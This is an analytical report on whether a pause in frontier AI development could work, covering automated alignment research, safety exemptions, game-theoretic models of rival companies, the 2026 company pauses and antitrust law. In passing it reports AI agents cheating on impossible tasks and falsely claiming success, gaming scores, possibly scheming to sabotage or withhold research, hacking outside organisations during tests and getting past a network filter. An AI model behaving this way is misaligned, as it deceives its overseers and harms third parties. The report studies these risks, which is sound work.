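One reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that normal science depends on conceptual insight too. The reader had found two very different figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long the brain takes to reabsorb a chemical messenger. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both figures. The reader's explanation was that one experiment had instead measured how fast the chemical clears from the gap between nerve cells. Carlsmith answered that once someone suggests this explanation, an experiment can probably test it.

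The reader then raised a harder problem, which is that people can usually check whether an idea is right when an AI says a paper has overlooked it, but they cannot check the AI's report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith said that capability researchers face a similar difficulty. They do, but an overlooked idea slows them somewhat, whereas in alignment it could leave a dangerous fault in a model that everyone believes is safe. Another reader pointed out that developers can recover from a failure in capability research and try again. Carlsmith agreed that capability research may be inherently easier to automate.

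Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute make the most pessimistic version of this argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026). Even assuming that the AI agents are not scheming (secretly pursuing aims of their own), they think automated research could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe. Nobody can safely release a very capable model to see whether it turns on people, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the model they care about. Experts can get that judgement wrong in the same direction without noticing.

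People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI's errors would be harder to find. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones the judges miss. AI also makes mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce far more than people can read. Spending half an hour on each of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed would take about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks.

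Reading more papers doesn't help much if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is honest as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose that all ten depend on one theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the results would look the same whether or not the model was scheming. The risk is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. However many more such papers the agents write, it cannot fall below

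*pc* / (*pc* + 1 − *p*)

where *p* is the original risk and *c* is the chance that the theory is wrong. With these numbers the floor is 2.4%. To get below it, somebody has to test the theory or find evidence that doesn't depend on it. Automated research makes extra papers cheap, but papers by copies of the same model are especially likely to share assumptions.

Agents may also be least reliable on the hardest questions. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. If part of the alignment problem can't be solved with current methods, agents working on it will face a similarly impossible task.

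Cheating was rare in the two experiments described above. Chen and colleagues confirmed it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of those cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, and none of the 39 became a reported result. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Poor research done in good faith was a much bigger problem, which fits Bowkis and colleagues' argument.

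A scheming agent would be a harder problem. Carlsmith notes that it could withhold good ideas as well as sabotage research, and people might not notice the missing ideas even if they could judge every paper correctly. Pistillo and colleagues write that an agent with authority over research could approve safety experiments that waste resources. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have become harder to oversee in recent generations.

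Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because every field that uses AI for difficult research will need to check the results, so companies will invest heavily in ways to do so. He recognises that the solution may come too late. A full pause could delay it further, because it would stop much of the commercial work on making AI better at tasks that are hard to score.

The disagreement is largely about how much of the work experiments can test. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy automated researcher without big, untestable conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that skill on checkable tasks will reliably carry over to uncheckable ones, since nobody can measure whether it has. A pause would be a good time for researchers to investigate this. They could give agents old problems whose answers people know but the agents don't, and count how often the agents'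 confident conclusions are wrong.

### What a safety exemption would have to cover

Carlsmith thinks that if a pause cannot last for decades, its key goal is to make room for alignment research, including automated research. An exemption for safety research would have to leave researchers enough compute and models capable enough to help, but the exempted work looks much like the work the pause is supposed to stop.

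The same agents can do both safety and capability research. *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* describes many alignment research tasks as typical software and machine-learning engineering, such as writing and debugging code, using compute and finding good data. Kirgis and colleagues list an existing benchmark in which agents train small language models to answer questions better within a fixed time. Chen and colleagues' agents do nearly the same thing with safety tests. Someone could turn their system into a capability project mainly by changing the tests.

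Capability and safety research can also use the same chips. The illustrative company described at the start spends 64% of its compute on capability research, which a pause would free. If the company moved all of that compute to safety research, most of its chips would be running experiments under the exemption.

The findings are even harder to separate. The table lists four safety projects of the kind that Chen and colleagues carried out or recommend, each with a plausible commercial use.

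| Safety project | How it could reduce risk | How it could advance capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model not to exploit flaws in its scoring | The model does what people meant | Reinforcement learning becomes more productive, because the model learns fewer tricks |
| Reduce unsupported claims | People can rely more on the model's reports | The model becomes a better product and research assistant |
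| Build realistic tests of agents that work for days | Researchers find faults that short tests miss | The company can use the tests as training tasks |
| Have an existing model train its stronger successor | People can use a familiar model to align a new one | AI takes over part of model development |

A company could therefore advance capabilities without lying. It might put its best people on the first project in the table, sincerely describe the work as alignment research, and come out of the pause with a much better training method. A less scrupulous company could train a larger model and claim it needed one to study how larger models misbehave.

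To prevent this, an agreement would have to settle at least these points:

- which models safety researchers may use, and whether these include unfinished or unreleased ones
- whether they may train models or only run existing ones
- how much compute they may use
- whether the company may put their findings into products or future models
- who decides borderline cases, and how quickly.

The rule on findings is the most awkward. Safety research done under the exemption would do nothing for a company's next frontier model if the company kept all the findings out of it. If the company could use them, it might also benefit from whatever they add to capabilities. Making it wait until the pause ends would delay this advantage but not remove it.

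### Limiting the exemption

The simplest rule would be a list of permitted work. Inspectors could compare each project with the list, and researchers would know in advance what was legal. But a list written before the pause would mostly contain work that people already understand, such as reducing known faults, and would leave out new lines of research that someone thought of during the pause. Broad entries like "alignment training" would permit most of the projects the rule was meant to stop.

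A list of what researchers may not do might work better. It could ban new pretraining runs, for example, and any training of a model more capable than the best one at the start of the pause. Inspectors could also adapt a check from Chen and colleagues, whose program rejects methods that clearly lower a model's scores in mathematics, knowledge or following instructions. Inspectors would instead flag methods that clearly raise such scores. This would catch careless violations but miss gains on anything the tests leave out. It also wouldn't stop a researcher from learning how to train models better and applying the lesson later.

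A cap on compute avoids disputes over a project's purpose. Chen and colleagues' work would fit easily under a low cap. At half an hour each, 1,601 training runs take about 800 hours on one chip, or roughly two days on sixteen, not counting the compute needed to run Claude. But small capability experiments would fit just as easily. Better algorithms would also make this cap less restrictive, as they would the treaty's ceiling. At the recent rate of improvement that Carlsmith cites, a developer with a tenth of its former compute could match its old performance in a little over two years. He expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, when fewer people would work on it with fewer chips, but automated research could speed it up again.

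A tight cap would most harm safety experiments that need agents to work for days at a time. An agreement could reduce the harm by setting separate limits for training and running models, with a generous limit for running them. That would help researchers observe existing models, but it would also let agents write and analyse more capability experiments.

Outside reviewers would look at what a project is for, what it has found and where the results go. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to assess training methods as well as finished models, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Reviewers with this access could ask why a team working on honesty needs a model twice the size. They could also use some of the figures that Chan and colleagues want companies to report, such as how research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI systems.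 If experiments labelled as safety work rose suddenly, reviewers would at least ask why.

Outside review is the most flexible of these remedies, but it depends on scarce experts. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, partly because each needed specialists and days of grading. Reviewers could not read every experiment that thousands of agents run, so they would have to approve whole projects and inspect samples. They could misjudge a project's purpose or become too friendly with the company. A review body with staff from rival countries would also have to keep each side's secrets from the other.

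Review is still the best way to decide what the exemption covers, because the purpose of an experiment can't be determined from a list of bans or by measuring compute. A compute cap is a useful backstop, since it limits how much a company can gain from a project that the reviewers misjudge. A short list of bans would keep reviewers from having to assess the obvious cases. Even with all three, some capability progress would continue, and the parties would have to plan for it.

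### A frozen model or a stronger one

Even with perfect separation, the models that safety researchers had when a full pause began might be too weak to do the research, and extra time would not necessarily help. Kirgis and colleagues' agents spent less than half of their budgets for model use and finished hours early, but their papers did not meet the required standard. The agents lacked judgement about what to do next, and a longer pause would not supply it. Better instructions and tools might. People could also provide the judgement, but the research would then move at a human pace again.

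Researchers could ask for a more capable model, but they would then be relying on a system that nobody yet knew how to make safe, for work in which they might not notice sabotage. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days has a mild form of this problem, because it reserves the newest and least understood model for safety work. Carlsmith also concedes that AI might become able to take over before it can do first-rate alignment research, in which case dangerous models would arrive before the ones researchers need.

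A possible solution is to increase capability in small steps, with a trusted model helping to align a slightly more capable one. In an early test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an unfinished version of the somewhat stronger Opus 4.8. The two scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions within about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and brought the unfinished model's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

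That result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The unfinished model had already had some alignment training, and the difference in capability was small. The score also came from the kind of behavioural audit that Sonnet 5 had been optimising for, and it covered only the ten known faults. Nobody tested whether a weaker model could correct a stronger one that was hiding its aims.

Carlsmith thinks an agreement should work in such steps anyway. Instead of relying on a single pause to solve the problem for good, he would keep the restraint in force at every new level of capability and let developers move up only when they meet that level's safety standard. The drawback is that people have to make the same difficult judgement repeatedly. If each safety assessment has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake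 is 23% over five steps and 40% over ten. An early mistake could make later ones more likely, because the misaligned model would help train and assess its successors.

Smaller steps keep the helper closer in ability to the model it has to align, which makes each assessment easier for the helper and for the people checking its work, but developers then have more assessments to get right. They might reasonably take a small step when the remaining faults are measurable and the new model stays tightly contained. They would have much less reason to do so if the frozen models had stopped producing useful ideas and nobody could say what was still missing. It would then be safer to use the remaining time for human research on the conceptual questions, even if that made the pause much longer than planned.

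## Would rival companies hold to a pause?

Raising capability in steps, with a safety judgement at each one, could take years. Throughout that time, each company could gain by secretly going faster than the others, and would know that its rivals could too.

### The temptation to cheat

Suppose two companies, A and B, have agreed to pause. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for them.

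| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

In a simple model, two rival companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. If B pauses, A gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and get 1, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. Axios described the AI companies' position in the summer of 2026 as this kind of situation, known as a prisoner's dilemma.

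Companies face the choice repeatedly, however, which allows them to punish cheating. Suppose each one pauses for as long as the other does, and races forever once it catches the other cheating. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with the present one. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

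3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A company has no reason to cheat on a pause if it gives the next round at least half as much weight as the current one, where a round is the time it takes the other company to notice cheating and respond. Most businesses would easily meet that condition if a round lasts a few months.

### Why the threat weakens near automation

The punishment is years of racing against an angry rival. It will not deter a company that expects to have left its rival behind by then, and the automation of AI research makes that expectation more plausible. Let *q* be the chance that one round of undetected cheating produces a decisive lead, after which the cheater gets 5 in every round. The condition becomes

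δ(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5

The chance of gaining a decisive lead, *q*, has the same effect on the pause as companies caring less about the future. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, the pause fails once *q* exceeds 44%.

The table shows how soon a violation would have to be detected on this basis, assuming that a company values profit a year from now at 80% of profit today.

| Chance of a decisive lead per month of cheating | Slowest detection at which the pause still holds |
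|---|---|
| 0 | 37 months |
| 5% | 10 months |
| 10% | under 6 months |
| 30% | under 2 months |

Whether companies hold to a pause depends on what they believe. If executives are convinced that a few months' lead will decide everything, they will be tempted to cheat even if they are wrong.

### When both companies fear the same catastrophe

The first table leaves out the danger that motivates the pause. Suppose that whenever at least one company races, the risk of a catastrophe that would hit both lowers each company's score by 3 points.

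| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −3, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets −3 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

A now prefers to pause if B pauses (3 versus 2), but still prefers to race if B races (−2 versus −3). Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because each company is willing to pause but only if it trusts the other to pause too.

If the shared risk subtracts *c* points, and *c* is more than 2, A should pause when it thinks the chance that B will pause is at least 1/(*c* − 1). That threshold is 50% when *c* is 3 and 20% when *c* is 6, so the more a company fears the risk, the less it needs to trust its rival. If *c* is less than 2, the original temptation to cheat remains. In an assurance problem, inspections help even if nobody is cheating, because they give each company reason to expect the others to pause.

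A company may also race because it thinks it is more careful than its rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces part of Amodei's November essay on the forum LessWrong, and a commenter there defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. The commenter supposed that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance if someone else does, which makes stopping alone a bad bet. If a joint pause would raise the chance to 95%, stopping first makes sense only if the others are at least 57% likely to follow.

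The argument is sound for a company that really is safer than its rivals, but every company can make it. If two companies each give themselves an 80% chance of developing AI safely and the other a 60% chance, at least one of them is wrong, and both keep racing.

### Two companies that choose their speed

Real companies can slow down gradually and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). They ask when companies that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

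At every moment, each of two companies chooses a speed between 0, a full pause, and 1, the fastest possible. A company's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, the highest capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while both companies' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Once either company exceeds it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. The risk never falls as the gap between capability and the threshold widens. A company that stops above the threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up.

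A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh reduce the danger of racing to one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − *g*)(α − β)  upper cutoff = (1 − *g*)α

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that both companies give up by slowing together. The upper cutoff is what one company gives up by slowing while its rival keeps racing, and it is higher because the slower company also falls behind. The result is three kinds of outcome for companies that start level at the threshold:

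- **Below the lower cutoff**, permanent pacing is impossible, because either company would earn more by racing whatever the other did in response.
- **Between the cutoffs**, pacing and racing are both stable. Each company does what it expects the other to do, as in the assurance problem.
- **Above the upper cutoff**, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not, because even a company facing a rival that never slows would gain by slowing briefly.

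The next table shows what this means for risk, using invented profit figures, α = 1 and β = 0.6 per year of full-speed progress, and a constant risk above the threshold.

| Speed of safety progress (*g*) | Yearly risk of disaster needed for stable pacing | Yearly risk above which a permanent race is unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 10% |

With these figures, two profit-maximising companies would accept a 15% annual chance of destroying themselves rather than slow to half speed. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would slow more readily if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

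The table also shows how automated safety research could make cooperation easier. The faster safety advances relative to capabilities, the less growth companies give up by holding capabilities to the pace of safety. Automating capability research first would have the opposite effect. In the earlier illustration, where capabilities sped up 6.9 times and safety research 1.8 times, a *g* of 0.5 would fall to 0.13.

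### Going first, starting late and hiding progress

Between the two cutoffs, a small loss can keep a company from slowing down first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a slight lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up, although the rival will race regardless. The leader would earn 0.3396 by slowing and 0.3448 by racing, a difference of 1.5%. With the same parameters, two companies that started level and both kept to the slower pace forever would each earn 0.40. The leader therefore gives up a much larger gain to avoid a small loss, because it cannot count on its rival to slow down too.

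Starting late makes pacing harder. When capability is only slightly above the threshold, it is worthwhile for the leader to stop until safety and its rival catch up. If safety is far behind, waiting would cost the leader too much profit and expose it to disaster for too long, so it keeps racing.

The threat of a race can sustain pacing in this model too. As long as the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat works whenever each company would rather both pace than both race. The simple game also required companies to care enough about the future, because a cheater gained 5 before anyone noticed. This model doesn't require that, because the rival sees a change of speed at once and responds.

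Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption of instant detection and suppose that a new model stays secret for a time *L* before release. A company that starts racing in secret gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which its rival can never close if both race afterwards. In the middle range, pacing is stable only if *L* is short enough. With the invented profit figures, a *g* of 0.5 and a discount rate of 50% a year, pacing is stable for delays of up to about 3 months if the yearly risk is 20%, 7 months if it is 22%, and 14 months if it is 26%.

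Actual delays fall within that range. Tech Trenches cites an October post by Amodei saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. An outsider who judged Anthropic by its released models would have been about four months behind. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten that lag.

### What the result depends on

The model's most important assumption for a pause at the point of automation is that safety advances at the same rate whatever the companies do. In reality, a company that stops training can give more chips and people to safety, which would raise *g* and make pausing more attractive. But automated safety research also depends on how good the AI models are, so a long, complete pause could lower *g*.

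Both companies are also assumed to know exactly where the threshold is. Real companies disagree about this, and one that believes its models are well below the threshold has no reason to slow down. Its rival could then conclude that it is cheating, even if it is acting in good faith.

In this model, the company in the lead earns higher profits but can never shut its rival out or escape the disaster. If a company expects superintelligence to let it do either, the result no longer applies, and its position is closer to the simple game with a high *q*.

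The scenario also has only two companies, with the same top speed. Because the risk depends only on the most capable AI model, a third company that never slowed down would leave the other two in danger, however carefully they paced their own work. Finally, stopping and resuming cost nothing in the scenario, whereas a real company would have to keep paying for staff and data centres during a pause.

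The model shows that a race between self-interested companies isn't inevitable. But nobody has measured the risk or the profit rates, so the model can't show which of the three ranges the AI industry is in.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic's new safety policy no longer committed it to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its earlier promise had meant accepting the worst outcome in the first table. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

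The first stops of the summer came after accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to improve their scores on a test of hacking skills. Similar incidents at other AI companies came to light over the following weeks.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI gives the dates in its own account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. A month later, it became the second leading company to reveal a pause, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

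OpenAI paused again in September, stopping more of its work than before. Press Trust of India traced the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

| Pause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
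| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and use with outside tools of its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards, with no date set |
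| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January |

The companies also held back finished models, including Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra, but this delays customers more than it delays development. OpenAI halted Astra's rollout in late September because of unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

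These pauses show that a frontier company can stop valuable work at short notice, but they are much weaker evidence that it would keep an agreement. The three in August and September followed the companies' own accidents, and a company whose agents have broken into other people's computers has legal and security reasons to stop regardless of what its rivals do. None of the pauses depended on a rival also pausing, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

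The pauses may also have hurt the companies less than it seems. OpenAI said in November that its September pause had hurt its competitive position. But Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position can use the chips freed by a training pause to serve paying customers.

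### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint. Amodei said no incident prompted it, and the company wanted better protection against theft of the new model and better alignment before it began training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to work such as alignment. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, and it would be half of a company's three-month lead.

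But the delay applied only to one large training run. Anthropic could still run smaller experiments and improve existing models through reinforcement learning. Tech Trenches points out that the company also kept releasing products. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, two weeks after Anthropic told investors about the delay.

Outsiders also cannot confirm that Anthropic lost any time, because they never saw its original schedule. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and moved on to spending its time and compute on the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Someone else replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

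Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's delay was not completely fake. Its stock market filing of 26 October already said that it had chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scornful, accepts for this reason that Anthropic moved something. How much capability progress the company gave up is unknown.

### What the others did meanwhile

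Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals. The article also quotes a Google manager who said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". KTVU reports that Google had its own accident in May, when Gemini hacked into three companies during a test, and that Google disclosed it in September after a newspaper inquiry.

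Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though ETV Bharat reported that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4.6 in August. In China, DeepSeek released an experimental model in August, according to Bloomberg, and Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6 in September, according to SiliconANGLE.

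These companies had no agreement to break. Their behaviour even fits the cooperative outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a company that is behind always races until it catches up. But this makes a rival's intentions hard to judge, because a company that plans to slow down after catching up behaves, until then, the same way as one that never will.

An executive's public support for slowing down doesn't show that their company would hold to a pause, either. Fudenberg and Koh list Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who backed Amodei's call for pacing in September. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but he publicly launched a competing AI company a few months later, according to Gizmodo.

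At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, which may have been the closest the companies came to an arrangement. Siddiqui notes that agreement might be hard to reach. Any deal would also have to satisfy antitrust law.

### Pressure from investors

A long pause would disappoint investors who have paid for growth. Axios estimated in summer 2026 that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one third of the country's wealth depended on the same shares. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest offering on record. In its filing, it warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

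Investors do not seem to have regarded the six-week delay as a disaster. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning it made headlines, though this is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Tech Trenches points out that funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a major index. A year's delay would be more serious for a company that had already committed to paying for new data centres.

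A joint pause could suit the leading companies' shareholders. In the first table, each company gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. They would save on training while still selling their existing models, and a rule that also bound newcomers would protect their position. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made a similar argument to Freedom Bunker's readers about Amodei's proposed law, which he thinks would let established companies write the rules and shut others out. If he is right, the leaders have a commercial reason to keep the agreement, but every company behind them has a reason not to join.

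Competition for staff, however, gives companies some reason to adopt each other's safety practices. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz thinks the effect is real but objects that Anthropic seeks this influence by trying to lead the field, which also spurs its rivals to race towards superintelligence. Recruitment can spread a practice that requires little sacrifice, such as publishing a safety technique, but nobody has shown that it could make a company give up months of progress.

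### A pledge by researchers

Employees might stop frontier work even if their companies will not. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge for individual employees. Each signer would promise to stop working on advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier company also sign. Signers could take leave, strike, or keep working but only on safety. The pledge has not been launched, and the paper does not set either number.

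The plan starts with a survey on whether researchers would accept any version of the promise. A secure website would then collect signatures under real names, which it would keep secret until the condition was met. Meanwhile, it would publish the number of signers at each company, without naming the companies, so people could see the total approaching the trigger.

This directly addresses the assurance problem. Signing commits nobody to stop alone, so a researcher who would stop only if others did can safely say so. Part of the inspiration came from biologists who agreed to halt their own work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

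Secrecy would be hard to guarantee. The website has to check that each signer really works at a frontier company without alerting the employer, and the author knows of no risk-free way to do that. If exposed, signers could lose their jobs, and foreigners on common American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face consequences beyond dismissal.

Requiring signatures from every company protects the signers but lets the least willing workforce block the walkout. The proposed list is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In the launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, only 18 of 1,134 signers worked anywhere other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, even though that letter asked them to give up nothing. An *N* of even 20 signatures per company would therefore have failed. Leaving out the reluctant companies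 would make the condition easier to meet, but one commenter estimated that less trustworthy laboratories were only two to five months behind. A year-long walkout at the leading companies would give those laboratories time to take the lead.

Automation also makes a walkout less effective. Suppose half of a company's researchers leave, so the human share of the work takes twice as long, while AI does its share ten times as fast as people used to. With no automation, research slows by 50%. If AI does 80% of the work, it slows by 42%, and if AI does 95%, by 26%. Under full automation, the walkout has no effect on the pace. The author agrees with a commenter that the period in which researchers could have a major impact this way may be ending. Researchers would therefore need to sign a pledge designed to take effect when AI takes over research well before that happens.

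## Would governments permit, require and keep to a pause?

In the United States, an agreement between AI companies to pause development might be illegal, even if they had good reasons for it. The government could make such an agreement legal and could also require unwilling companies to join. If the pause included China, the two rival governments would also have to keep their word to each other.

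### Competitors who agree to stop

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But some, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning a court condemns them without considering why the companies made them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If a court saw it as a limit on output, the companies would lose without getting to argue that the danger justified it.

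The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, assesses the versions described in *Coordinated Pausing*. A company that pauses on its own, even under public pressure, faces little legal risk because it has made no agreement. A formal joint promise to pause is much riskier. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

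The provisions that would make a pause reliable would also make it easier to attack in court. Firm commitments, a duty to notify the other companies, inspections and penalties for cheating all help to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A cautious lawyer might advise the companies to leave these provisions out, and each company would then have less reason to trust the others.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead doubts that judges would be more receptive to the claim that competition itself is too dangerous in AI. But he sees a possible distinction, because an AI catastrophe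 would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test.

Other lawyers disagree about how serious the problem is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. He thinks they are protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which a restriction can be lawful if it is a necessary part of a legitimate joint project. His argument works better for a pause attached to shared safety research than for a promise to stop with no joint project.

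John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the companies have hurt their own case by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could have proposed writing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a side effect. The law firm Holland & Knight advises similarly in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court would see a promise that "we will collectively slow capability development" very differently from a plan to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable.

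This makes pacing legally easier than a full stop, at least when companies pace themselves through a shared standard. They could agree, for example, that a model able to hack at a certain level must pass certain alignment checks before its developer continues. Each company would then move as fast as its own safety work allowed. But the standard would have to be a minimum that companies were free to exceed. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

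On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they claim a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. As evidence of an agreement, they cite the employees' statement of July and the approving replies to Amodei's essay, which all came on 12 September, the day the essay appeared. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

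The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove either an agreement or a loss, because agreeing in public that the industry should slow down is not the same as making a deal to do it, and Google later released four Gemini 4 models that autumn. A real pause would be easier to sue over. If it reduced the value of a subscription by $2 a month for each of 50 million people over six months, they would lose $600 million. Antitrust plaintiffs can claim three times their loss, so the companies might owe $1.8 billion.

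Only companies that cooperate bear these costs. In the earlier example of two companies that both fear a catastrophe, each gets 3 if both pause, and a company that races while the other pauses gets 2. If the agreement's expected legal cost exceeds 1 point, racing becomes the better choice again. Antitrust law could therefore prevent a pause even between companies that trust each other completely.

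### Guidance, an exemption or an order

Official guidance would be the quickest remedy. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, have opened a joint inquiry into how competitors may collaborate. Several submissions ask them to protect cooperation on AI safety. Felstead suggests that new guidelines could describe when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason instead of being illegal per se. Companies would then know what the federal agencies were likely to do. But guidance wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from bringing their own cases.

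Congress could go further and exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. Congress wrote the closest one, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for joint research rather than agreements to stop research. Amodei asked in September for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work on shared safety requirements.

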